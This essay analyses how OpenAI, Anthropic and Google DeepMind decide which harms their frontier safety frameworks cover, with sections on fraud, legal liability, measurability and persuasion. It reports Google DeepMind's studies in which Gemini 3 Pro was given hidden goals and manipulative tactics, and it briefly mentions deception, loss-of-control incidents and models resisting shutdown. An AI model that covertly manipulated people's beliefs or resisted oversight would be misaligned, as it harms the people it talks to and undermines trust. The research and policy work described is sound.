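Anthropic gives competitors a larger role, arguing that society should care about "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore commits to following its own recommendations for the industry only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

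In both frameworks, the company uses the comparison with rivals only to decide how to handle a danger that is already in scope. If companies also used it to set the scope, bioweapons could drop out of every framework as soon as one developer released a capable model without safeguards.

### Large-scale fraud as a test case

OpenAI lists fraud as neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. A hypothetical example suggests that lack of novelty is not the reason, although it would be the obvious explanation because fraud is so old.

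In 2021, a hypothetical scam gang employs 1,000 telephone callers at $6,000 a year each. Each caller makes 50 calls a day, 300 days a year, so the gang makes 15 million calls at 40 cents each. One call in 1,000 succeeds and the average victim loses $2,000, so the gang takes $30 million. It then replaces the callers with AI agents that can hold a convincing conversation for one cent a call, and makes 1.5 billion calls. At the same success rate, it takes $3 billion and spends $15 million. Making that many calls with people would have required 100,000 callers and $600 million in wages.

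The AI version passes the "net new" test because the gang could not have worked at that scale or cost in 2021, and a gang of its size could not have hired 100,000 people.

**Plausible.** It passes this criterion too, since the path from a convincing AI caller to a stolen deposit is short and easy to describe.

It is less clear whether the harm would be **severe**. If the minimum for severe harm is $200 billion, it would take 67 such gangs together to reach it. But they would have to make about 100 billion calls a year, roughly a dozen for every person on Earth, and it is hard to believe that one in 1,000 would still succeed. Fraud would reach the threshold more easily if AI also made each attempt more persuasive or each theft larger.

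OpenAI wants risks to be measurable with tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. A developer could test how often a model persuades volunteers to hand over pretend money, but losses from real scams would also depend on how quickly banks froze transfers, how many calls telephone companies blocked and how suspicious people became. OpenAI could therefore reasonably doubt that this test meets its standard.

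**Instantaneous or irremediable.** A victim feels the loss of $2,000 at once, but a loss of that size is not severe harm. The harm becomes severe only as many thefts add up over a year, and during that year banks, police and telephone companies can act to prevent more. Because the severe harm is gradual, it would have to be irremediable to meet this criterion, and OpenAI could fairly argue that the available countermeasures show it is not.

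If AI agents emptied millions of bank accounts in one day, the fraud might meet all five criteria, but it would mainly be hacking, which OpenAI already tracks. The case for excluding ordinary fraud has to rest mainly on how quickly the harm occurs and whether it can be corrected, and partly on the doubts about severity and measurement.

### Who says that existing law covers other harms

The other meaning of novelty concerns existing law, but it is surprisingly hard to find developers making this argument in their own name. The debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have been a natural occasion. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic sent three letters about it between them, but neither company argued in those letters that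 existing law takes care of fraud, discrimination or defamation.

OpenAI (2024) came close to saying the opposite. In a letter opposing the bill, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were "best managed by the federal government", whose agencies already "have the resources and knowledge to manage crises related to AI risks". For more everyday harms, he suggested that states could "develop targeted AI policies to address issues like potential bias in hiring, deepfakes". In his account, existing institutions were suited to the gravest dangers, while lesser harms might need new legislation. He was dividing the work between federal and state governments so that no state would regulate national security.

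The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument on behalf of a business coalition, describing the safe development of AI as an issue that is "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber, 2024). This argument is also about who should regulate frontier AI, and it doesn't distinguish new dangers from old ones.

Anthropic (2024) argued from incentives, telling the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2024 that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks. It asked her to narrow the bill to those risks and remove provisions that did little to reduce them. One of these would have made cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, which Anthropic said "duplicates existing federal requirements". This is the closest any of the letters comes to arguing from existing law, and it concerns a single provision.

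A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, calling catastrophic risks "the most serious and the least likely to be addressed well by the market" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, another California bill on frontier AI, and wrote that the choice was between developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Neither statement depends on existing law being adequate for other risks.

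The frameworks don't make this argument either. For harms outside its framework, Anthropic refers to its own Usage Policy and research. In explaining how it handles persuasion, OpenAI says it works with lawmakers in Florida and California to support new state bills on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). OpenAI does mention existing law when it discusses nuclear weapons, but only as one of the obstacles to studying the danger.

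Three letters and an endorsement, all about California bills, are a small sample, and developers may well argue differently before Congress or federal agencies. But anyone who attributes the argument to developers in general would need better evidence than these documents.

### Whether existing law is enough

The argument deserves an answer whoever makes it, because it would offer a reasonable way to divide the work between courts and safety frameworks. It depends on law working better against everyday harms than against catastrophic ones. It isn't enough that fraud and discrimination are illegal, because making biological weapons and breaking into a hospital's computers are illegal too. After most frauds, the victim is alive to complain, a court can work out who was responsible, and somebody could pay the sum involved. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat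 of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

Anthropic nevertheless wanted to use lawsuits against catastrophic risk. Under the scheme it proposed in July 2024, developers would publish safety plans and decide what went in them, and the state would mainly check that developers were honest about their plans. If a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor plan could share liability even if somebody else had misused its model. Anthropic presented this as "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", the law under which people sue for injuries. The scheme covered disasters with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The threat of liability would deter a large company much more at the lower end of that range, where it could pay for the harm, than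 at OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The main objection to relying on existing law for lesser harms is that it often doesn't hold developers responsible for them. Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. An AI model is different because its developer can train it not to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to look into "potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and take reasonable measures against them. The same reasoning applies to lesser harms, since a developer can also train a model not to run a telephone scam. If existing law needs clarifying before a court will hold developers responsible for an AI-assisted massacre, it presumably needs clarifying for AI-assisted fraud too. Until then, a company whose model made the scam calls may owe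 the victims nothing, even though the gang that used it broke the law.

Existing law is also hard to enforce. In the fraud example, 1.5 million people lose $2,000 each, which is painful but seldom worth a lawsuit, and the gang may live in a country that won't extradite its members. Discrimination can be even harder to pursue, because an applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn why. The market is unlikely to fill these gaps. Scam victims usually aren't customers of the AI company, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Amodei's point about market failure therefore also applies to fraud, although fraud does far less damage than the disasters he had in mind.

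The other half of the argument, that existing law is not ready for the new dangers, has better support. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported in its coverage of SB 1047 that existing law mainly protects whistleblowers from retaliation in cases involving violations of state law. An employee who warned that a model was dangerous might have no such violation to report. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the authorities about a model capable of causing critical harm.

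In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but if the state wins, it will be harder to argue that courts cannot deal with the dangers that developers wrote their frameworks to address.

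Developers don't directly answer the objection about weak enforcement in their letters, but their position implies that legislators should close a gap in fraud or discrimination law by changing that law. Kwon offered to work with states on such "targeted" measures. Amodei urged California to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use SB 1047 for "unrelated goals". He thought one of the worst things that could happen to the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules.

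This is sound advice to legislators. A better fraud law would protect people from every scam, including those that involve no AI, and a bill about bioweapons is an odd place for it. It is a less convincing reason for a company to leave fraud out of its own framework. Legislation can take years, and Anthropic doubted that Congress would act even on catastrophic risks "in the necessary window of time". A developer can change its framework at any time and act before anyone has lost money. New legal duties have already led OpenAI to set risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its compliance document, although persuasion does not meet the company's own criteria.

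## Whether a harm can be measured, and the case of persuasion

OpenAI has never said which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Two of them, "plausible" and "measurable", concern what a developer can find out about a danger, not how bad or how new the danger is. A developer can therefore leave a harm it considers grave out of its framework if it cannot reliably tell when a model has become able to cause that harm.

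### Why a threshold needs a causal path and a test

Suppose a company promised never to release a model that could undermine democracy. Its engineers would not know what to test. One might check whether the model writes convincing fake news, another might check whether it can break into voting machines, and a third might argue for counting any model that puts journalists out of work. Before testing, the company needs a threat model that describes who would use the model, what they would get from it and what would happen next. OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires such a path to harm, which the company can use to identify the ability it should test for.

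Under the "measurable" criterion, the test result also has to rise and fall with the danger. OpenAI wants tests with high precision (the share of flagged models that are dangerous) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that are flagged). Say a company tests 20 models, four of them dangerous, and its test flags five, including three of the dangerous ones. The test has 60 percent precision and 75 percent recall, so the company holds up two harmless models and lets one dangerous model through. Nobody can calculate these figures for catastrophes, because there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check the results against. Developers have to rely on experts to judge how closely a test resembles real conditions.

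Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a fairly complete example of how to measure the risk from hacking. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could automate. Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning level, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

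Even in the established categories, test results can be only loosely linked to harm. Google says that its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. It calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm" because so much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. It therefore also looked at early results from a randomized trial in which novices attempted physical laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Harms are measurable to different degrees, so a developer has to decide how loose a link between test and harm it will accept.

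The criterion also gives developers an incentive not to build tests, since a developer that never tries to build one for some harm can truthfully say that it has none. OpenAI's wording reduces this problem a little. It counts any test that the company can "construct or adopt", including one built by someone else, and it commits OpenAI to improving the science of measurement for its Research Categories.

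### Measurement within catastrophic risk

Developers can exclude even the gravest harms because they are hard to measure. OpenAI (2023) tracked nuclear and radiological threats in the same category as chemical and biological ones, but in version 2 it moved the nuclear and radiological threats to the research list, partly because of the secrecy around nuclear weapons. A company can't grade a model's advice on building a warhead if the correct answers are secret. The scarcity of fissile material is a different kind of reason, because it makes the path to a weapon less plausible regardless of how well a test works.

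OpenAI still builds safeguards that stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about weapons, and it checks how well the models refuse. It can measure refusals without knowing how useful the answers would have been.

Google keeps nuclear threats in the same domain as biological ones and tests for them. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found its nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but not much more useful than what was already on the web. Outside evaluators rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. These tests don't show whether a model could help with the classified parts of the work, but they give some evidence on whether it adds to public knowledge, which is much of what OpenAI's "net new" criterion covers. Incomplete testing is a reason to be cautious about where to set a threshold,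 but Google's practice suggests that a developer can still set one.

Anthropic once gave a similar reason for having no threshold for hacking. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that could pose serious risks but for which the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic promised to run tests and consult experts in the meantime. This may be the origin of the unexplained gap in version 3.4, though the models have become a good deal better at hacking since then.

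Ease of measurement is also why Anthropic began with AI research rather than research in other fields. The company employs AI researchers and can observe what its models do for them. Version 2.2 also used a checkpoint based on software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model could not complete a wide range of these tasks on its own, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research.

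But measuring a model's contribution to research is very different from measuring a catastrophe. Google calls its threat models for automated research "abstract, uncertain, and novel" and does not try to quantify the resulting harm. It still set thresholds at levels where it judged that models would need stronger protections. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement, though it describes the consequences as hard to predict. Uncertainty about the eventual harm is therefore not enough to explain leaving persuasion out.

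### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

In December 2023, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said the list came from an effort to find the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. It therefore considered persuasion a necessary category at the time.

OpenAI was concerned mainly that a model could produce, at almost no cost, the kind of strong persuasion that usually takes people a lot of effort, such as a long personal conversation or a carefully produced podcast. The company therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

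| Level | What the model's content can do | What OpenAI thought would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap, moderately skilled help for biased journalism, political campaigns and scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections and democratic outcomes |
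| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so a High score for persuasion would have been enough to prevent its release.

The lower half of the scale is easy to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to read an op-ed or an AI-written article and compare how far their opinions move. They cannot run the same experiment with a country-wide change agent as the comparison. The leader of a national movement also relies on fame, timing and an organization, and OpenAI did not explain how to separate these from the persuasiveness of the content. A direct test of the Critical level would mean trying to persuade volunteers to harm their own interests. The levels that would have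 restricted releases were therefore the hardest to apply. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" at the time and left the details of the evaluations for later.

### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI explains in one paragraph of Version 2 why it dropped the category. It says that it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, that it still studies its models' persuasive abilities, and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It then limits the framework to risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

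That last sentence can be read in two ways. OpenAI may have meant that persuasion falls short of its definition of severe harm, since a successful propaganda campaign might not kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Or it may have meant that persuasion doesn't meet all five criteria, without saying which one it fails. The only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find was that persuasion fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. That is a reasonable guess, because people usually have time to answer propaganda, but severity fits the wording at least as well.

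An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the problem was measurement. He told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapons attack or a cyberattack. He considered it reasonable to handle such risks through OpenAI's terms of service.

If this had been OpenAI's main reason, however, persuasion would have been a natural Research Category, like nuclear weapons, but it is on neither list. A Research Category must have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm", so OpenAI either doubted that persuasion had this potential or thought it could deal with persuasion better elsewhere.

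In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included evaluations of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). In version 2, OpenAI mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, both of which are Research Categories. The framework no longer covered the danger that a model might be too good at changing people's minds.

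The need for societal solutions is not a very convincing reason to remove persuasion. A pandemic would call for societal solutions too, and OpenAI's plan for the Critical level in biology combines a halt on development with contributions to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI could have treated persuasion the same way.

Several critics whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed thought the removal was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people with little understanding of AI or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally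 that companies would give risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI cites no test results in its paragraph on persuasion, so it does not ease this concern.

### Anthropic's footnote and Google DeepMind's threshold

Anthropic stated the measurement reason more plainly in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy. It recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Unlike the claim that persuasion isn't severe enough, this reason would no longer apply once researchers understood the subject better, so it is a reason to postpone a commitment. Persuasion is still not among the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy.

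Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts through conversations with the model, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company said the threshold built on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had also developed new evaluations involving human participants.

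In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory", describes the research behind it as "nascent" and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. The definition gives no figure for how large a change in belief would count. When the company added its lower Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, it set one for weapons and one for misalignment and machine-learning research, but none for manipulation.

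Google DeepMind also accepts that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It therefore recommends protecting a model capable of such manipulation from theft at the same security level as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, and argues against measures that would hold back innovation much more. If Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI's reasoning, OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework for much the same reasons that Google DeepMind gives for not adding still more security.

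### What Google DeepMind's experiments measured

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method in detail. It reports nine studies covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants recruited through online work platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Each participant first rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a control group read about it on flip cards. The cards favoured one side, as the model did, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted information. Participants then rated their belief again and did two further tasks, in which they could commit in principle and then commit money. At the end, the researchers explained the experiment and quizzed participants to make sure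 they understood it.

The researchers divided the participants who talked to the model into two groups. For one group, they told the model to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate anyone, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They measured what they call propensity by counting the manipulative tactics in the transcripts, and what they call efficacy by the changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour.

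The model could manipulate when told to, and it did change people's beliefs and behaviour. Its effects differed significantly between countries and varied by subject. King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that it was least effective on health, where researchers looked at people's preferences among dietary supplements. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a developer can't get a general score for manipulation from a single experiment. It has to choose the settings that matter most and test each one, probably in more than one country.

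Recruiting thousands of volunteers is slow and expensive. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript takes far less work, and Akbulut and colleagues explain that developers could use such counts before a release if they closely predicted the effect on people. But in their study, the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict their success. Tests of whether models *try* to persuade have the same limitation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reported that in August 2025 four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects, but this doesn't show that anybody would have believed them.

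The need for human volunteers is a practical obstacle for OpenAI, which releases models often and wants automated tests that can keep up with those releases. The obstacle isn't decisive, because OpenAI also provides for slower, more expensive studies, such as laboratory work in biology.

More fundamentally, the efficacy measure doesn't isolate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments for the person to examine. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 on the belief scale may have been manipulated or persuaded by a good argument. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy".

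The distinction matters because facts seem to persuade people well. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than personalization or model size. They also cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold based only on persuasive power would restrict models that are good at explaining things as well as those that are good at deceiving people.

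Akbulut and colleagues also cite studies in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and than people who were paid to persuade. Those results would put the models at Medium or above on OpenAI's old scale, but OpenAI couldn't tell from them how close the models were to High.

Google had already used its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it in November 2025. It found the model more effective at manipulation than the non-AI baseline, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and below the alert threshold. Google's summary of the results gives several figures for hacking but none for manipulation. The comparison with the non-AI baseline matters most because Google DeepMind defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI.

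### From a changed mind to a severe harm

Akbulut and colleagues looked for small effects on individuals that could indicate a larger danger to society. They did not try to cause serious harm, which they point out would be indefensible in an experiment. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors", though in the same post she describes the company's materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world".

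A hypothetical election shows how much the experiments leave unanswered. Ten million people vote, and one candidate leads by 100,000 votes. In an experiment, a conversation with a model causes 4 in 100 people to switch from the leader to the opponent. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, because the leader loses one and the opponent gains one.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Share of the effect that lasts until the election | Votes switched | Reduction in the lead |
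|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 10% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 120,000 | 240,000 |

The experimental result is the same in every row, but the effect on the election ranges from a fifth of the lead to more than twice the lead. These figures hold only if the other candidate doesn't use the same model to win the votes back. A reversed election is also not, by itself, a severe harm as OpenAI defines it. To show that it led to one, somebody would have to estimate how many more deaths or how much more economic damage the new government would cause than the one it displaced would have.

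A long chain of assumptions also connects a biology test to a pandemic. But attackers who want to build a weapon or break into a power grid often lack the skill, and a model that provides it removes a real obstacle. Political campaigns may lack attention and trust more than good arguments, and a better argument doesn't automatically bring either. OpenAI requires tests to "closely track" severe harm, and this is probably the best case for saying that tests of persuasion don't. The case is weaker for a popular chatbot, whose users already give it their attention and often trust it. The developer also knows how many people use the product and for how long, so it could estimate the first column of the table better than anyone else.

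In one respect, persuasion is also easier to measure than the risk of a pandemic. Researchers can observe how conversations change the beliefs and choices of thousands of people, but they can't run a trial to see whether novices will start a pandemic.

Average effects can also hide the people most at risk, as Radsch's objection suggests. If Google DeepMind's nine studies were equal in size and split evenly into three groups, each group had about 374 people. If a model could dangerously manipulate one person in 1,000, there would be a 69 percent chance that any given group contained no such person. A chatbot with 100 million users would have 100,000 such users. If 5 percent of them were gravely injured as a result, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company might notice the pattern in time to correct it, but it would be unlikely to learn of the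 danger beforehand from an experiment of this size.

### Manipulation in OpenAI's compliance document

Harmful manipulation reappeared as a risk in May 2026 in OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

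In the document's section on risk tiers, OpenAI describes three levels of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Manipulation has a heading in the same section, but OpenAI does not appear to set any levels for it. Under that heading, OpenAI says it may substantially change "this risk tier" but does not describe what a model in that tier could do. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

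OpenAI attributes this to the "nascency" of manipulation as a risk area. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it wrote all three, with examples. The missing manipulation threshold suggests that severity was never the only obstacle, since the compliance document has a far lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework.

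OpenAI instead thinks that monitoring after release may be the best approach to these risks. This is sensible for influence operations, because a group that runs hundreds of fake accounts leaves traces in how it uses a model, and no test before release could reveal them. Monitoring is less suited to a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, because there may be no malicious customer to find, and a victim who trusts the model has little reason to complain.

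Google DeepMind designed its threshold and experiments around these direct conversations, so its work is of limited help with influence operations, but it covers the part of the problem that monitoring is most likely to miss. In March 2026, two months before OpenAI published the compliance document, Google DeepMind released the materials other researchers need to run similar studies. OpenAI could use them, as its "measurable" criterion allows, to measure how far its own models move people's beliefs and choices, though it would still have to decide how large an effect is too large.

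## Making frameworks usable by governments and other developers

Google DeepMind released its manipulation materials so that other researchers could repeat its experiments. Developers similarly want rivals to copy their safety frameworks and governments to turn them into rules, which gives developers another reason to keep the list of harms short. A legislator can define a biological weapon in a sentence, and a rival has little to lose by promising not to help anyone build one. Harm to public debate is much harder to define, and any definition would start a political argument.

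### What "exportable" means

Anthropic sums up its approach to risk as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and explains the words in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

- **Proportional:** safeguards should match the danger that a model poses. The most capable models get the strictest protections and weaker ones get more freedom, so that the company doesn't slow its work for no benefit.
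- **Iterative:** nobody can foresee which protections will suit models far beyond today's. Anthropic therefore measures its models regularly and revises its safeguards, and the policy itself, as it learns.
- **Exportable:** other organizations should be able to adopt the approach. Anthropic wants to prove by example that a company can combine safety with innovation, to set "a new industry standard", and in the long run to offer lessons for regulation.

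Proportionality, as Anthropic explains it here, means that a weaker model needs weaker protection, which doesn't settle whether the framework should cover fraud. The iterative principle, if anything, supports adding harms as researchers learn to test for them. Exportability is a reason to keep the list short, because rivals would have to build a test for each extra harm and legislatures would have to agree on another clause. But Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion in the policy.

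The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that the risks in these frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions" and that international laws and norms may already apply to some of them. By contrast, it says that cultural factors might shape how people see other AI risks. It adds that the universality of the chosen risks makes them well suited to safety engineering methods, such as technical assessments and defined thresholds.

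This is true of biological weapons, but it is also true of harms that developers leave out, such as fraud and the sexual abuse of children, which nearly every country outlaws. The Forum also describes one of its agreed domains, advanced autonomous behaviour, as "entirely novel" and lacking established methods of assessment. This domain covers systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves rapidly. Developers included it although officials had no treaty or standard test for it, so developers can't have required risks to be easy for governments to recognize.

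### How developers have made the case

Anthropic had officials in mind from the start. According to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, by 5 October 2023, less than three weeks after publishing its first policy, it had written to the UK government about nine areas of safety that the government had outlined, including "responsible capability scaling". In its answer on that area, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that its policy focused on risks where a model could directly cause "large-scale devastation", and that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It had modelled its safety levels loosely on the U.S. government's biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Officials who knew those rules could easily follow the idea, but no comparable scale exists for misinformation.

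Anthropic's chief executive made the argument to governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would improve on one another's versions and governments would turn the best elements into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight, rather than copy Anthropic's text into law.

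Amodei also described how much work the policy had taken. He had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, a co-founder had spent half of theirs, and several teams had to hire heavily to meet its requirements. These figures support keeping the list of risks short, though Amodei didn't use them to argue for that. A smaller company might accept that much work for two or three dangers but not for twenty.

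By 2024, Anthropic was asking for legislation. Its post *The case for targeted regulation* names three elements of effective rules, which are transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and "simplicity and focus". Anthropic argues that rules should be "as surgical as possible" and easy to understand and implement. It says the post discusses weapons and cyberattacks, and not nearer-term risks such as deepfakes and child safety, because it deals with risks "which aren't well-addressed by regulation today" and which appear in models that take a great deal of computing to train.

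The remark about today's regulation implies that existing rules handle deepfakes better. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made that argument in their letters on California's SB 1047, and Anthropic offers no evidence for it here. The remark about computing is more persuasive. People can make deepfakes with small, cheap models, so a law aimed at a few very large developers would miss much of the problem. Anthropic notes that a frontier model, by contrast, requires hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes it the easiest thing for a government to track.

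That is a good reason to put deepfakes in a different law. It is a weaker reason to leave them out of a company's own framework, because a developer can control what its models do even if someone else offers a cheaper tool.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework". The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from misaligned autonomous models. Anthropic compared the framework to its own policy and to those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It said a legal requirement would stop companies from withdrawing what they now disclosed voluntarily.

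### The appeal to national security agencies

Developers who focus on weapons can also draw on knowledge that governments already have. Anthropic preferred federal legislation partly because it could use the federal government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had made a similar argument in his letter on SB 1047. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024) advises companies to disclose, where appropriate, how home governments helped them define their thresholds.

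Governments also plan for disasters on this scale. The Frontier Model Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. It also cites the definition from FEMA, the U.S. emergency agency, which refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". A company that talks about mass casualties therefore uses a category for which officials have budgets and staff.

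But governments have experts on fraud and discrimination too. Developers seek official help with weapons because they need it more there than with fraud. Banks and telephone companies can explain how scams work, but weapons knowledge is secret, so only a government can confirm whether a model's advice on a nuclear warhead is correct. Developers could still ask a consumer protection agency about scams.

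The shared vocabulary didn't make officials take the danger seriously, either. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, because the technology still looked mundane. He thought the evidence had become undeniable only in the previous few months, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious cybersecurity risks. Catastrophes may be easier to define than social harms, but they are harder to believe in before they happen, whereas officials could see deepfakes and biased hiring software throughout those years.

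### The Seoul commitments

The argument had its first large test in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai as well as the large American developers. Each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", a passage reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. The UK Government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

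At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The commitments do not quantify "severe". That probably made it easier for sixteen companies from several continents to sign, but it also let each company decide what the word meant. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure, and gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at hundreds of billions.

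Many companies followed through. METR's comparison includes frameworks from ten of the sixteen signatories, and from NVIDIA and Magic, which had not signed in Seoul. It includes none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, though those six may still have frameworks.

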